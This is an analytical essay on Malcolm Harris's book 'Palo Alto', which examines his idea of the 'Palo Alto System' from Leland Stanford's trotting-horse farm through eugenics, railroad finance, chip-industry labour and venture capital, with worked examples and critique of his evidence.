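# Malcolm Harris's "Palo Alto" and the idea of the Palo Alto System

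## What the book argues

*Palo Alto: A History of California, Capitalism, and the World* (2023), by the American journalist Malcolm Harris, follows Palo Alto from the California Gold Rush to the technology companies of the 2010s. The city, which has about 68,000 people and lies between San Francisco and San Jose, adjoins Stanford University and is the unofficial capital of Silicon Valley. Harris argues that the Valley grew rich on an unusually concentrated form of capitalism, not on the genius of its founders. Local News Matters' *In 'Palo Alto,' Malcolm Harris unmakes Silicon Valley's myths* (2023) lists Leland Stanford, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among the men whose reputations he attacks.

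Harris calls the way this capitalism works the "Palo Alto System". The phrase comes from a horse farm that Stanford, a railroad president, ran on what is now the university's campus. Palo Alto Online's *What hath Palo Alto wrought?* (2023) quotes Harris as writing that a thorough account of the System "explains a lot about California, the United States, and the capitalist world".

### The author and his materials

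Harris was born in Santa Cruz in 1988 and moved to Palo Alto while in elementary school, according to the California magazine Alta. The Los Angeles Times reports that he was arrested at his high school for handing out leaflets telling students they could skip the state's standardised test. In 2011 he joined Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against economic inequality, at its first planning assembly. His first book, *Kids These Days* (2017), treated his own generation as "human capital", the economist's term for skills and habits that make a person productive and that others can invest in. Harris argued that young Americans were putting ever more into their schooling and work and getting less back. "I'm a Marxist, I wrote a Marxist book," he told the Los Angeles Times, adding that he thought this was the best way to get at the truth of the history.

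In *Malcolm Harris*, a May 2023 interview with Olunkwa, Harris said he had sold *Palo Alto* to the publisher as a mixture of memoir and local history of about 80,000 words, but turned in a quarter of a million, with most of the memoir gone. He had also planned to visit archives, but the pandemic prevented it and he worked from published books instead. *The Children of California Shall Be Our Children* (Beitler, 2023) credits him with archival research, but by Harris's own account the book is mainly a synthesis of what other historians had found. Its originality lies in the connections he draws.

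The book opens with a wave of suicides among Palo Alto's high-school students, which overlapped with Harris's own years there. In a short summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, also titled *Palo Alto*, Harris asks why a place that was accumulating wealth at an extraordinary rate also had an extraordinary rate of suicide among the children who stood to inherit it. He uses this coincidence as a starting point for his investigation, though it proves nothing by itself.

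### Why California

Harris's argument rests on the Marxist idea of capital as wealth that its owners invest to produce more wealth. Owners have to keep finding a return or lose their place to others who do, so personal greed matters little. A kind mill owner and a cruel one face the same pressure to cut costs, and either would eventually lose the mill by ignoring it. Harris therefore calls capitalism an impersonal force. *A reckoning for Silicon Valley* (Burns, 2023) quotes his claim that what drives the period "isn't fate or human nature; it's capitalism". The book's epilogue, as quoted in The New Republic, describes "an impersonal system that acts through people toward the increasing accumulation of capital".

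Investors were already seeking returns in many places by 1848, when the discovery of gold in the American River set off the Gold Rush, so Harris still has to explain why California matters more than Lancashire or Massachusetts. His answer is mostly about speed. He chose as his epigraph a letter that Karl Marx wrote in November 1880 to Friedrich Adolph Sorge, a German émigré who had helped found the first socialist party in the United States. Marx asked Sorge for something "good (meaty)" on economic conditions in California, because nowhere else had capitalist centralisation caused so shameless an upheaval so fast. The letter is weak evidence, since Marx was asking for reading matter rather than reporting a finding, but it does show that the idea of California as an extreme case is older than Silicon Valley by most of a century. Smithsonian Magazine's *How California Took Over the World* explains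 that capitalist relations grew gradually from feudal roots across much of the world, whereas in Harris's telling capital "hit" California "like a meteor".

Violence is part of this explanation. Harris told Tumin (2023), in *Slowing Our Roll on Silicon Valley*, that about 300,000 Indigenous people lived in California before Spanish colonisation, which cut their number to around 150,000. Their societies nonetheless lasted well into the nineteenth century. The Gold Rush followed, and with it a campaign of killing, partly funded by the state, that Harris calls genocide. The population fell to 30,000 in barely twenty years, according to an estimate that Smithsonian Magazine takes from the book. The new owners of California found few older institutions in their way because settlers had destroyed them.

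While working through this history, Harris came to a comparison that changed the book. He told Chen in *Malcolm Harris on Palo Alto, Political Awakenings, and Being Replaced by Robots* that nineteenth-century California was, for most purposes, an overseas colony of the United States and had more in common with a place like Algeria than with the East Coast. He means "overseas" literally. Before the transcontinental railroad, he explained to Olunkwa, a traveller from the east either crossed the territory of several Indigenous nations or sailed to Central America, crossed it on foot and took another ship north. On this view, Americans took a distant coast because it had things they wanted and then colonised eastward from it, contrary to the familiar picture of a frontier moving gradually west.

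Harris's comparison of California to a colony suggests how unremarkable men could become magnates. They represented capital in a far-off place and could, in his phrase, "found themselves anew". The comparison also helps explain why employers came to sort their workers by race, since white newcomers could claim land and others could not. Harris also uses it to explain why movements that saw themselves as part of a worldwide anticolonial struggle, including the Black Panthers, appeared in California. The comparison is weaker as a description of legal status. California became a state in 1850, with its own elected governor and senators, so "colony" has to refer to how settlers treated land and labour there, not to how Washington governed the settlers.

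Harris writes that engineers, many of them from Stanford University or its surroundings, then carried Californian methods to colonial enterprises around the world. The best known is Herbert Hoover, a member of the university's first class and later US president, who managed mines in Australia and China. Harris thinks California also set the pattern within the United States. KQED's *New Social History 'Palo Alto' Tells a Story of Laborers and Exploiters* quotes his line that the state, with its high profits and its workforce split between well-paid and badly paid groups, "modeled capitalist discipline for the nation". In an interview with Hager, *The Obscene Invention of California Capitalism*, he says that historians disagree about when capitalism began, but much less about when it succeeded as a global system, which he says happened when California, China, Japan and Australia joined it.

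This is meant to justify telling a world history through one suburb. In *California Uber Alles*, an interview in the Seattle paper The Stranger, the interviewer asked Harris whether the places in the book are replaceable if the individuals are. Harris said they are, up to a point. In a system that takes in the whole world, he said, "you can find the whole in every part", and he named histories of St. Louis and upstate New York that do much the same thing. But he also thinks Palo Alto deserves exceptional study because of that last link.

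Harris treats Palo Alto as both a sample of the system and a source of it, and these claims need different evidence. If Palo Alto is a sample, its history only has to illustrate how capitalism works, and St. Louis would have served as well. For it to be a source, methods developed there should turn up later in other places, and a historian should be able to say who took them. Much of the disagreement about the book comes from the difference between these claims.

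### How capitalism "made use of" people

Harris states his theory of history at the end of the first chapter, in a passage quoted at length in The Nation's review. He is interested less in the personal qualities of the men and women he describes than in "how capitalism has made use of them". He asks what job was open in the economy of the time and why a particular founder was in a position to take it, rather than what was special about the founder, as biographers usually do. KQED reports that "forces, not men" is a refrain in the book.

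KQED reports Harris's claim that capitalism would have produced other great men had the ones in his book been absent. A. P. Giannini is an early example. The standard account presents him as a visionary. PBS's *A. P. Giannini* describes the San Jose-born son of Italian immigrants who lent to immigrants when other bankers refused and kept his banks open until nine or ten at night so that workers could use them. He founded the Bank of Italy in 1904, as Giannantonio recounts in *A.P. Giannini*, and it grew into Bank of America. Harris does not dispute this career, and he writes that "The point of this story isn't that he was a bad man." He focuses instead on the opportunity Giannini took. California had rich farmland and many small growers, a lot of them immigrants whom established bankers would not serve. Someone was going to make money by lending to these growers and organising them into cartels,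 and that person would probably come from outside the existing banking elite. On this view, another outsider would have filled the role without Giannini.

The strength of the claim depends on how one describes Giannini's job. Some banker would probably have found California's immigrant farmers, but it is harder to believe that any such banker would have gone on to build a system of branches on Giannini's scale, and no one can test this.

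Harris denies that this is fatalism. "People aren't puppets," he writes, and pulling on a person creates "the conditions for rebellion". People who see how the system is using them can begin to tell their own wishes from the demands of their situation, and may resist. The book therefore also profiles people who did, including the union organiser Karl Yoneda, the Ohlone activist Rosemary Cambra and H. Bruce Franklin, a Stanford English professor and Maoist who organised against the Vietnam War. In his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Harris borrows Marx's formula that people make their own history but not in circumstances they have chosen. He adds that a book about impersonal forces contains so many life stories because we can only understand those forces through people and what they did.

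His imagery does not always keep this balance. Leland Stanford is "a happy monkey dancing for history's organ grinder", and Smithsonian Magazine's impression was that Harris treats his main characters mostly as puppets. In practice, the book gives the resisters more room to act than it gives the capitalists. Burns complains that the book is ultimately a set of biographies, which raises the question of whether Harris has explained events or only retold them.

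### Leland Stanford

Leland Stanford, the founder of Palo Alto, was born in Watervliet, New York, in 1824 and went west as a young man. He and three other merchants, who later called themselves the Associates, built the western part of the first transcontinental railroad, largely with public money and Chinese labour. He was president of the railroad, served one term as governor of California in the 1860s, and used the title "Governor" for the rest of his life. Harris says that Stanford was the least competent of the four partners, and that the others made him their public face so that he would take the blame if anything went wrong.

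In 1876 Stanford bought the land at Palo Alto, where he bred and trained trotting horses. His only child, Leland Jr., died as a teenager in 1884. The next year Stanford and his wife Jane founded a university in the boy's name. It opened in 1891, two years before Stanford died.

Harris argues that Stanford left San Francisco because of class conflict. During the 1870s, white workers gathered outside his well-known mansion on top of Nob Hill to shout at him. They held him responsible for bringing in Chinese labourers, and so for lower wages. Harris told Olunkwa that rich people who want to escape such protests move to the suburbs, but there was no suburb yet, so Stanford had to build one. This account fits the book's thesis, perhaps too neatly. Harris told Tumin that the crowds did not worry Stanford much, though other people were worried for him. The protests are a plausible reason for the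 move, but they do not rule out a simpler one, that Stanford needed a great deal of land to raise horses on a grand scale.

### Two senses of "Palo Alto System"

In its narrow sense, the Palo Alto System was the way Stanford and his head trainer, Charles Marvin, developed horses on the farm. They trained colts very young, picked out the promising ones early, and bred from them and sold them on that promise. Harris told Marsh and Pareene, who host a *New Republic* podcast, that the System "starts as—and really is" a way of training horses.

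He then extends the name to a way of running people, firms and investments for the highest return on potential. Harris calls this a "regimen of capitalist rationality" with an "exclusive focus on potential and speculative value". Potential here means early signs of future performance that somebody can measure and price before the performance exists. Speculative value is what a buyer will pay now for returns that may come later. When Hager asked for a present-day example, Harris pointed to start-up finance, where founders work on "the presentation of potential" and may sell a company before it is really a company. The extension is his own. He admitted to Marsh and Pareene that nobody at Stanford today knows the term, though he expects that people there would recognise the idea if they heard it described.

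Readers have interpreted the System quite differently, perhaps because its broad sense covers so much. The Los Angeles Times describes it as selective breeding, first of horses and then, through eugenics (the programme of improving a population by controlling who has children), of human beings. For Smithsonian Magazine, it is above all about getting the most value from labour at the lowest possible cost. Protean Magazine's *The Here of Magical Thinking* describes it more broadly, as a structure that maximises the exploitation of people and nature. Chen calls it a machine that makes and exploits human capital, which links it to *Kids These Days*. The New Republic writes of data and control used for profit. Kamiya's *Palo Alto, Marxian nightmare* treats the System as the epitome of capitalism.

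These readings overlap, and Harris's book has material for all of them, but a fact that supports one can be irrelevant to another. A railroad that pays Chinese labourers less than white ones is exploiting labour, whether or not any of them shows early promise. A psychologist who tests schoolchildren and helps the high scorers is selecting on potential, and may not employ anyone. An investor who buys a company with no profits because it might become enormous is doing something close to what Stanford's customers did when they paid for a fast colt. Harris's own definition stresses potential and speculative value, so it fits the psychologist and the investor much better than the railroad.

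## From training horses to selecting people

A trotter is a horse that races at a trot while pulling its driver in a light two-wheeled cart. Stanford Magazine's *What You Don’t Know About Leland Stanford’s Horses* (2005) compares a fast nineteenth-century trotter to a modern race car. Leland Stanford started driving trotters in 1869 because his doctor told him to, and within two decades he owned more than 700 horses. He also had a theory about how to train them.

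Most trainers left a colt alone until it was three or four years old, then broke it to harness and built it up with long, steady work. Hoffman describes the usual method as "heavy shoes and slow miles" in *Palo Alto Stock Farm and Tattersalls Sales Arena*. Stanford, by contrast, wanted to develop a horse's speed before the stamina to hold it for a mile. His head trainer, Marvin, recalled in *Training the Trotting Horse* (1890) that Stanford believed a horse should go a short distance at close to its top speed, stop before it tired, get its breath back and go again. Horsemen called these dashes "brushes".

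The plan failed when Marvin first tried it in 1878. He started with two older horses, Occident and Abe Edgington, which had trotted a mile in 2:19 and 2:22 (minutes and seconds) on ordinary training. After ten days of brushes they struggled to manage 2:40. He went back to the old routine and they recovered, but Stanford insisted on another attempt and they slowed down again. Marvin eventually blamed himself. He had asked for far too many dashes of a furlong (an eighth of a mile), which seemed short to a man used to mile heats, and mature horses recover from fast work more slowly than colts. Others on the farm took more persuading. In a letter printed at the front of Marvin's book, the trainer Joseph Cairn Simpson remembers that while Marvin was away someone had to put hurdles across the track to stop the staff from working the horses over longer distances.

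Young horses did much better. In 1879 the farmhands were chasing yearlings around a paddock to see how they moved, and they rounded off the corners because the colts kept stopping there. After several improvements the paddock became a miniature oval track, which Marvin called the kindergarten. The covered version was barely a hundred yards around. A colt ran loose on the track, with protective boots on its legs, while two men inside the rail cracked long whips to urge it down the straights and to check it when it broke into a run. Each lesson lasted about fifteen minutes. Hoffman writes that foals took lessons in harness at five months, but Marvin says they wore no harness until they were twelve to fourteen months old. They then did four to six short bursts of speed a day, each 150 to 200 yards long.

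By Stanford Magazine's count the farm's horses set 19 world records in a row, and in 1891 they held the mile record for every age group. The filly Sunol trotted a mile in 2:18 at two and in 2:10½ at three. (Harness Racing Museum's *Sunol* (1994) gives the second time as her mark at four, but Marvin's book, which came out in the month she turned four, dates it to the previous November.)

### What the buyers paid for

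Harris writes of the farm that "instead of optimizing for adult speed, they optimized for visible potential," a line quoted in The New York Review of Books. Singer (2023), another reviewer, describes Stanford's real breakthrough as selling information about horses, because an early trial let a buyer see before anyone else that an animal was likely to produce winners.

Marvin's chapter on early training supports their financial argument. A breeder who let his horses mature had to feed them for six or seven years before he knew what they were worth. Few buyers would wait that long either, because they wanted "the blood that trots young". Marvin also claimed that after three months of training on the miniature track, he could identify the best horses as reliably as anyone could three years later.

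The farm also used early trials to choose its stallions. Marvin spent two hard seasons on the offspring of Mohawk Chief, then the leading sire at Palo Alto, and never found one that could trot a mile in 2:40. In 1880 Fred Crocker, a son of the stallion Electioneer, broke the record for two-year-olds, and Electioneer became the pride of the farm. Because Fred Crocker was a gelding and couldn't be bred, his record was valuable to breeders mainly as information about his father. But Electioneer himself had passed no such test. Stanford had bought him unraced at the age of eight, against expert advice, so the farm's most important choice rested on Stanford's own judgment.

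Buyers paid for both promise and proven speed. Marvin sold the colt Bell Boy as a yearling for $5,000, after the horse had trotted a quarter of a mile in 38 seconds. The buyer resold him for $35,000 once he had a record as a two-year-old, and he later sold for $51,000 at auction. Stanford had sold him on potential, and most of the profit went to later owners, who sold him after he had proven his speed.

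Arion had already set a record of 2:10¾ at age two, according to the Harness Racing Museum's *Arion*. The Canton Citizen's *True Tales from Canton's Past* recounts that when the breeder J. Malcolm Forbes asked Arion's price, Stanford said nobody would pay it, then named $125,000 when Forbes asked again. Forbes paid it, more than anyone had ever paid for a horse of any kind. Part of the money was for speed Arion had already shown. The rest was for races he had not yet run and foals he had not yet sired, which is speculative value in Harris's sense.

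Harris's word "instead" is harder to defend. Marvin denied that early speed came at the expense of adult speed, and argued that a colt trained from infancy would make a better mature horse than one left idle until five. The best horses from Palo Alto did keep improving. Arion trotted in 2:07¾ at four, and Sunol reached 2:08¼ in 1891, when she was five and lame. These few champions show that the farm had not given up on adult speed, though not what early work did to the average colt. Much of Marvin's book also has nothing to do with selection. Its advice on shoes, bits, feeding and rest would be just as useful to someone who owned one horse and never meant to sell it.

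Harris also says that the farm accepted that its training would injure some horses. In words Singer quotes, it was "better to snap a yearling's tendon than feed him to age five" and see the tendon go then. Marvin comes close to this when he calls a horse that goes wrong at two "a cheaper failure" than one that goes wrong at ten. But he assumed that a horse without the necessary constitution would break down whenever it was trained, and he repeatedly warned his readers not to exhaust a colt. He was less careful when a record was at stake. In October 1887 a filly in Kentucky took the yearling record from Palo Alto, and Marvin trained his own yearling, Norlaine, twice a day to win it back. He admitted that he might have broken her down, and added that the farm never let such considerations stand in the way of its colt records. Norlaine trotted the mile in under 2:32 and stayed sound. Marvin's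 willingness to risk injuring her makes Harris's charge believable, but he gives no count of injured colts that would show how often the farm took such risks.

### One hundred imaginary colts

An invented example shows why early testing can pay even when it is crude. Suppose a farm has 100 foals, ten of which would become champions if they stayed sound and had proper training. Each costs $100 a year to keep. The farm can test them at age one and keep the best 20, or it can keep all 100 and test them at five. The early test injures ten horses, including one future champion, and misses three more champions that develop late. The late test makes no mistakes. The example leaves out training costs and income from selling rejected horses.

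| | Test at one | Test at five |
|---|---|---|
| Colts kept to age one | 100 | 100 |
| Colts kept from one to five | 20 | 100 |
| Cost of keep | $18,000 | $50,000 |
| Colts injured by early testing | 10 | 0 |
| Champions found | 6 | 10 |
| Cost per champion | $3,000 | $5,000 |

The early test misses four champions in ten but costs less for each one it finds. Waiting costs another $32,000 and saves four champions, at $8,000 each, so a farm that could sell a champion for $20,000 should wait unless it can breed more foals. The $50,000 spent on late testing would pay for early tests on about 277 foals, which would yield sixteen or seventeen champions at the same rates. Early selection therefore suits an owner who has a large supply of candidates, and who then has little reason to find out what became of the ones he rejected.

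After a stable fire killed nine horses, including Norlaine, in April 1888, Marvin replaced them partly with horses that the farm had turned out as unpromising. The stable still had a good season, and several horses besides Sunol set new records. Marvin does not say which of them, if any, had been rejects. The episode makes it easier to see a weakness in his boast about picking the stars early. The colts he picked were also the ones he kept training, so their success does not prove that the others lacked talent.

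### Jordan, Terman and the gifted child

Eadweard Muybridge, whom Stanford had hired to photograph horses in motion on the farm with a row of 24 cameras, claimed that this work was the germ of the university. *The Emergence of Genetic Rationality*, a history of American biology, presents the claim as hard to take seriously, but treats it as a clue that the photographs were for training living beings to suit an industrial society.

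In Harris's account, David Starr Jordan, Stanford's first president, brought the System "out of the barn and into the classroom". Under Jordan, the university taught an evolutionary doctrine called bionomics, which was closely tied to eugenics. According to CalMatters's (2023) summary of the book, followers of eugenics stretched Darwin's theory to justify racial segregation and forced sterilisation. Harris writes that Jordan and his colleagues wanted to find promising young white people and train them intensively to hold off what they saw as racial decay.

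Like the farm, Jordan's programme joined early selection to controlled breeding. But Marvin timed a colt before judging it, whereas Jordan's programme had already decided by race who deserved a trial. The closest thing to this at Palo Alto was Stanford's ban on pacers, horses that move both legs on one side together. Horsemen of the day looked down on the gait, and Stanford would not have it on his farm, however fast the animal, so he never looked for good pacers. Pacing turned out to be about four seconds a mile faster than trotting, Stanford Magazine reports, and Electioneer's most successful descendants were pacing within two generations.

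Lewis Terman, a psychologist who came to Stanford in 1910, provided a way to measure people, as the stopwatch had measured horses. He helped popularise the idea that a single number, the intelligence quotient (IQ), could express a person's intelligence, and the Stanford-Binet test carries the university's name because of him. He was also a eugenicist who believed that Black and Mexican people were innately less intelligent, and he used this belief to defend segregation. He was particularly interested in children with very high scores, whom he studied as a group. According to a passage from Harris in The Nation, Terman assumed that an adult's potential was always visible in the child, though surroundings could decide whether the child lived up to it. Marvin held much the same view of colts. He thought no training could make a trotter out of a horse without natural speed, but poor handling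 could ruin a horse that had it.

Terman then undermined his own study by writing the children in it letters of recommendation that vouched for their genius. If a child with such a letter later did well, Terman could not tell from his results whether the cause was the intelligence he had measured, the letter, or both. The horses Marvin picked also had an advantage, since they got the best training, but they were timed over a mile, and a recommendation could not change their times.

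According to a well-known story, Terman's study tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez as boys and left them out because their scores were too low. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. If the story is true, it disproves the assumption that potential always shows in childhood, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the test worked on average. Two misses might be a small error rate among a large number of children, and nobody tells stories about the rejected children who grew up to do nothing remarkable. A fair trial would follow everyone who took the test, above and below the cut-off, but Terman's letters had already biased that comparison. Missing a few future physicists matters little to an institution with plenty of applicants, just as missing late developers mattered little to the imaginary farm, but a rejected child may lose a place or a scholarship and never learn why.

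Terman also trained his own son Frederick as intensively as Marvin would have trained a good colt, The New York Review of Books relates, and William Shockley Sr., a Stanford engineering professor, did something similar with his son William. Frederick Terman became Stanford's dean of engineering and then its provost. The younger Shockley, besides his work in physics, brought the semiconductor business to the area. The magazine credits their success to "helicopter parenting plus nepotism", but nepotism fits oddly with a theory of selection, since a trainer looking for the fastest colt should not care whose it is. When professors pick their own sons and then help them advance, it is hard to tell whether they are finding talent or handing down their position.

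Shockley also became notorious as a racist and a lifelong enthusiast for eugenics. Harris disagrees with a biographer who called the origin of these views "unknown and unknowable". He argues that Shockley was repeating principles he had grown up with and had learned through his father. This explanation shows where Shockley could have picked up the ideas and makes them look much less like a private quirk. Yet such ideas were common in America at the time, as the same review points out, so a boy could have absorbed them in many towns that had no horse farm like Palo Alto's. Frederick Terman, whose father was a leading eugenicist, had at least as direct an exposure to them, but he is remembered for building up a university rather than for promoting eugenics.

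### The deaths in Palo Alto and at Foxconn

Harris extends the argument to the student suicides that open his book. He compares them with a series of suicides in Shenzhen, China, among young workers at Foxconn, the company that assembled iPhones. According to Singer, Harris argues that both had the same root cause. Harris writes that Stanford University had "switched from colts to young people" but was still "a breeding and training project". Students competing for places at such universities and workers on the assembly line both had to work ever harder.

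Palo Alto's students and Foxconn's workers both faced demands for more work, but early selection plays little part in that similarity. Palo Alto's schools and parents cared about what the students might become, while Foxconn needed people to work long shifts for low pay right away. Capitalism might still lie behind both kinds of pressure, but the horse farm helps to explain only the pressure on the students.

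Another difficulty is that the deaths in Palo Alto began before the iPhone went on sale. Harris told the radio station WNYC that they began when he entered high school (*Silicon Valley’s History of Fumbles with Capitalism*). First Things' *Ambitious Nihilism* (2024), by a writer one class ahead of him at Palo Alto High School, puts the first in 2002, five years before Apple sold an iPhone, when Harris must still have been in middle school. The two series of deaths later overlapped, but the one in Palo Alto began without any connection to Foxconn's iPhone factories. Harris could fairly reply that academic pressure, and the economy behind it, were older than the phone.

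The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrote a report of some 200 pages on the local deaths but, as Harris himself told WNYC, could not find a particular explanation. KQED reports that local prevention workers have also worried about contagion, in which one suicide appears to contribute to the next. Contagion would help to explain why the deaths gathered in one town over a few years, and school pressure could still have harmed some of the students. Contagion also means that a cluster need not have an equally unusual local cause. To trace the deaths in both places to one economic system, a researcher would need to compare suicide rates there with those at equally demanding schools and factories elsewhere.

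## Labour, public money and venture capital

Harris also uses the Palo Alto System to describe how Californian businesses raise money and hire workers. The horse farm is a less useful example here because Stanford ran it on a fortune he had already made. It shows how an owner might pick winners, but not where his money came from. For the businesses in Harris's history, it helps to ask who provided the money, who did the work, and who profited from gains that were still only expected.

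### The Central Pacific Railroad

Stanford and the other Associates built their railroad east from Sacramento through a company called the Central Pacific, using very little of their own money. The Pacific Railway Acts of 1862 and 1864 gave two companies the use of federal credit and public land, much of it taken from Indigenous nations. The companies were supposed to sell the land to settlers and repay their loans with the proceeds. The historian Richard White, whose book *Railroaded* covers the transcontinental lines, calls these laws "the worst acts that money can buy". He told Thompson (2025), in *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, that they left the risk with the government and guaranteed the profits to private owners. Eastern railroad executives had calculated that traffic would never cover the cost, and Congress had to double the subsidies in 1864 to get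 construction going.

The railroad companies needed still more money, but capital was scarce in the United States after the Civil War, so they turned to Europe, above all Germany. The Rothschilds looked at the bonds and declined. The companies borrowed against their equipment, their track, the land they were meant to be selling and eventually their future profits. Buyers were wary and paid perhaps $75 for a bond with a face value of $100. At 6 percent interest, the railroad would pay $6 a year on the $75 it had received, an effective rate of 8 percent, and still owe the full $100 at the end.

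The Associates could grow rich from a company in this condition because they also owned the construction firm it hired. They made money from building the line, whether or not anyone made money from running it. White says the men behind the transcontinentals understood how profitable debt can be when somebody else is responsible for it. The railroad's borrowing fits Harris's definition of the System better than its low wages do, because lenders who accepted future profits as security were relying on earnings from trains that had not yet run.

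White's account is harder to reconcile with Harris's theory of history. As The New York Review of Books paraphrases that theory, capital sometimes needs railroads and so makes use of a Leland Stanford. But according to White, the government first backed the line to keep California in the Union during the war, and private investors had to be coaxed. The railroad was not obviously needed for freight either, since steamships carried goods more cheaply by way of Panama. The western railroads eventually bought the steamship company so that they could raise its rates. Construction still went on in bursts. Fortune (2026) counts three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, with spending in the early 1870s reaching $400 million a year, nearly 5 percent of the American economy. Harris could answer that a government at war was also serving capital, but a theory that fits both eager and reluctant investors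 does not explain much about either. The Central Pacific eventually repaid its federal loans under a settlement reached in 1899, so the public's lasting contribution was the land and the risk it had carried for three decades.

Harris told Olunkwa that the Associates needed workers who had nowhere better to go, so they relied on Chinese immigrants to build the line. Irish labourers left whenever someone struck silver nearby, because white immigrants could claim land. Indigenous people could still live off their own land. Chinese immigrants had neither option. They were also very good at the job. Many came from coastal regions with a long history of large construction projects and of working with gunpowder, and Harris says they outpaced a crew of famous Cornish miners.

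Drawing on the historian Mae Ngai, Harris argues that these men were wage workers, not the slaves or "coolies" of older accounts. They worked under Chinese labour contractors, who also put down unrest, and they earned less than white workers with similar skills could have. They could still afford to import large amounts of food from China, and recent research suggests that they organised and won raises. The Associates got skilled labour at a discount because the workers lacked alternatives.

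### Hoover's mines and the Pentagon's orders

In Harris's account, Herbert Hoover took this way of hiring abroad. As a young engineer he worked for Bewick, Moreing, a London firm that managed mines for investors, and he later became a partner. In China he turned from gold to coal, and he was there for the Boxer Rebellion of 1900, an uprising against foreign power that Harris describes as a reaction to the plunder of such resources. Harris told Olunkwa that Hoover later recruited Chinese workers for mines in South Africa, much as the Associates had for California. Harris calls the technique "arbitrage", which means profiting from a difference in price between two places, in this case the price of labour.

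Burns fairly objects that Harris writes as though Hoover were following a plan from the stock farm. British employers had been shipping indentured workers from India to their colonies since the 1830s, so Hoover, as an engineer working for a London firm, could have thought of doing the same without having studied at Stanford.

Until well into the twentieth century, an inventor around Palo Alto who wanted to bring an electronics product to market usually had to raise the money in the East. Lee de Forest, a radio pioneer who worked at Palo Alto's Federal Telegraph Company in the early 1910s, fought a string of patent disputes with East Coast companies and often lost. Burns describes military contracts as the solution. They began with telegraph research during the First World War and grew enormously from the Second World War onward, supporting both new firms such as Varian Associates and established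 ones such as Hewlett-Packard. At Stanford, Frederick Terman brought in Pentagon contracts on a similar scale.

A company that sells half its shares to raise $1 million gives up half of whatever it is later worth, while a company that receives a $1 million military order keeps all of it. The public therefore paid for much of the region's early development without gaining any claim on the fortunes that followed. It did get the equipment it ordered, so the contracts were a better bargain than the railroad bonds, and they look like a subsidy mainly where military research later led to civilian products. Burns notes that the arrangement was awkward for the many local believers in laissez-faire, and that the semiconductor industry soon managed without public funds.

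### Chips, kitchens and stock options

William Shockley started his semiconductor company in 1955 with backing from Beckman Instruments of southern California. Two years later, eight of his employees left to found Fairchild Semiconductor. Their money came from Fairchild Camera and Instrument of New York, so the region still relied on eastern capital. That changed a little later, when people who had prospered at Fairchild began to back others. Don Hoefler, the journalist who popularised the name "Silicon Valley", counted 126 semiconductor companies that came out of Fairchild, including Intel and AMD. Former Fairchild employees also founded Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia, two of the Valley's best-known investment firms.

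Fairchild opened its first overseas factory, in Hong Kong, in the early 1960s. Harris writes that over the following decades chip companies moved most of their fabrication to Mexico, South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and filled the manufacturing jobs that stayed in California with Vietnamese and Filipina women. Employers believed that Asian women were less likely than Mexican American women to organise for higher wages. According to Burns, companies also liked to hire several groups of immigrants at once because they expected differences in language, culture and legal status to hinder unionisation, which they often did.

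Harris calls the resulting workforce bifurcated. A fairly small number of engineers, most of them white, earned good salaries and received stock options, while a much larger number of workers, most of them not white, did badly paid industrial work in California and abroad. An option gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today, so it is worth a great deal if the company grows and nothing if it doesn't. The options connect this division to the rest of the Palo Alto System because they gave engineers a stake in expected gains, while the women on the line earned a wage for work already done. Harris also told Olunkwa that Apple engineers who bought houses nearby in the 1980s held something like a stock option on the whole region, and that such a house has since gained as much in value as its owner has earned.

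A 2016 report by the advocacy group Silicon Valley Rising, cited in the New York Review of Books, found that only 10 percent of the Valley's technology employees were Black or Latino, while most of the subcontracted cleaners, cooks and shuttle drivers were. But people of Asian descent now hold a large share of the engineering jobs, so the division of labour no longer separates white workers from everyone else as neatly as it did at Fairchild.

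Apple is Harris's main example of the divided workforce in the computer industry. As Chen summarises the book, Apple won an important early contract with Xerox because it could make computers without union workers. It relied on immigrants, some of whom had left countries torn apart by America's wars against communism. Harris is more interested in this labour than in the familiar story about Xerox's ideas. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and windows, in 1973, and within a decade Apple was selling machines that looked a lot like it.

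Harris told Olunkwa that Apple's "real invention" was its way of building computers. A company like IBM had large plants and trained employees with benefits and families to support. Apple had a network of immigrant women who put components into circuit boards in their suburban kitchens, paid by the piece, until the work moved overseas. This helps explain Apple's low costs. It explains Apple's success less convincingly, because rivals could have hired the same women, and Harris himself says that Apple charged premium prices for what was then a very good product.

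### The arithmetic of venture capital

Venture capital is money invested in young companies in exchange for shares, in the hope that a few large successes will pay for many failures. The New York Review of Books cites the usual rule of thumb that about 90 percent of start-ups fail. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of ten companies and nine become worthless. The tenth has to return $10 million for the fund to break even, and $30 million for it to triple its money. In practice failed companies often return something, but the fund still depends on a few large successes.

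| Companies that succeed | Return each success needs for the fund to break even | Return each success needs for the fund to triple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 times | 6 times |
| 1 in 10 | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times | 300 times |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5,000 times | 15,000 times |

An investor who thinks this way will turn down good businesses. A company with a 90 percent chance of doubling its investors' money returns 1.8 times the investment on average, while one with a 2 percent chance of returning it 200 times over, and otherwise nothing, averages 4 times. The second is the better bet for anyone who can make it often enough. A fund with ten of these long shots has an 82 percent chance of losing everything, but with a hundred the chance falls to 13 percent. The method suits an owner with many candidates, as it did on the horse farm.

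The last row of the table is realistic. In 2010 a group of entrepreneurs and venture capitalists put $1.6 million into a start-up called UberCab. When Uber sold shares to the public nine years later, their stake was worth just under $8 billion, nearly five thousand times what they had invested. Uber was still losing money, so the early investors who sold then made their money from other people's expectations of future profits. They did better than Stanford had with Bell Boy, whose later owners made most of the money.

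American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) says that Uber lost $33 billion over its first fourteen years and argues that its investors created its valuation by telling a story. The story proved partly true, since Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, but many of its 2010 backers could cash out years before anyone knew that.

The drivers did most of the work but had neither the job security nor the perks of Uber's office staff. In 2020 Uber and other companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. The Real News Network calls it the most expensive ballot measure in the state's history. Voters passed it, and California's highest court upheld it in 2024. Harris's argument about divided workforces is strongest here, because Uber fought so hard and so openly to keep the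 division.

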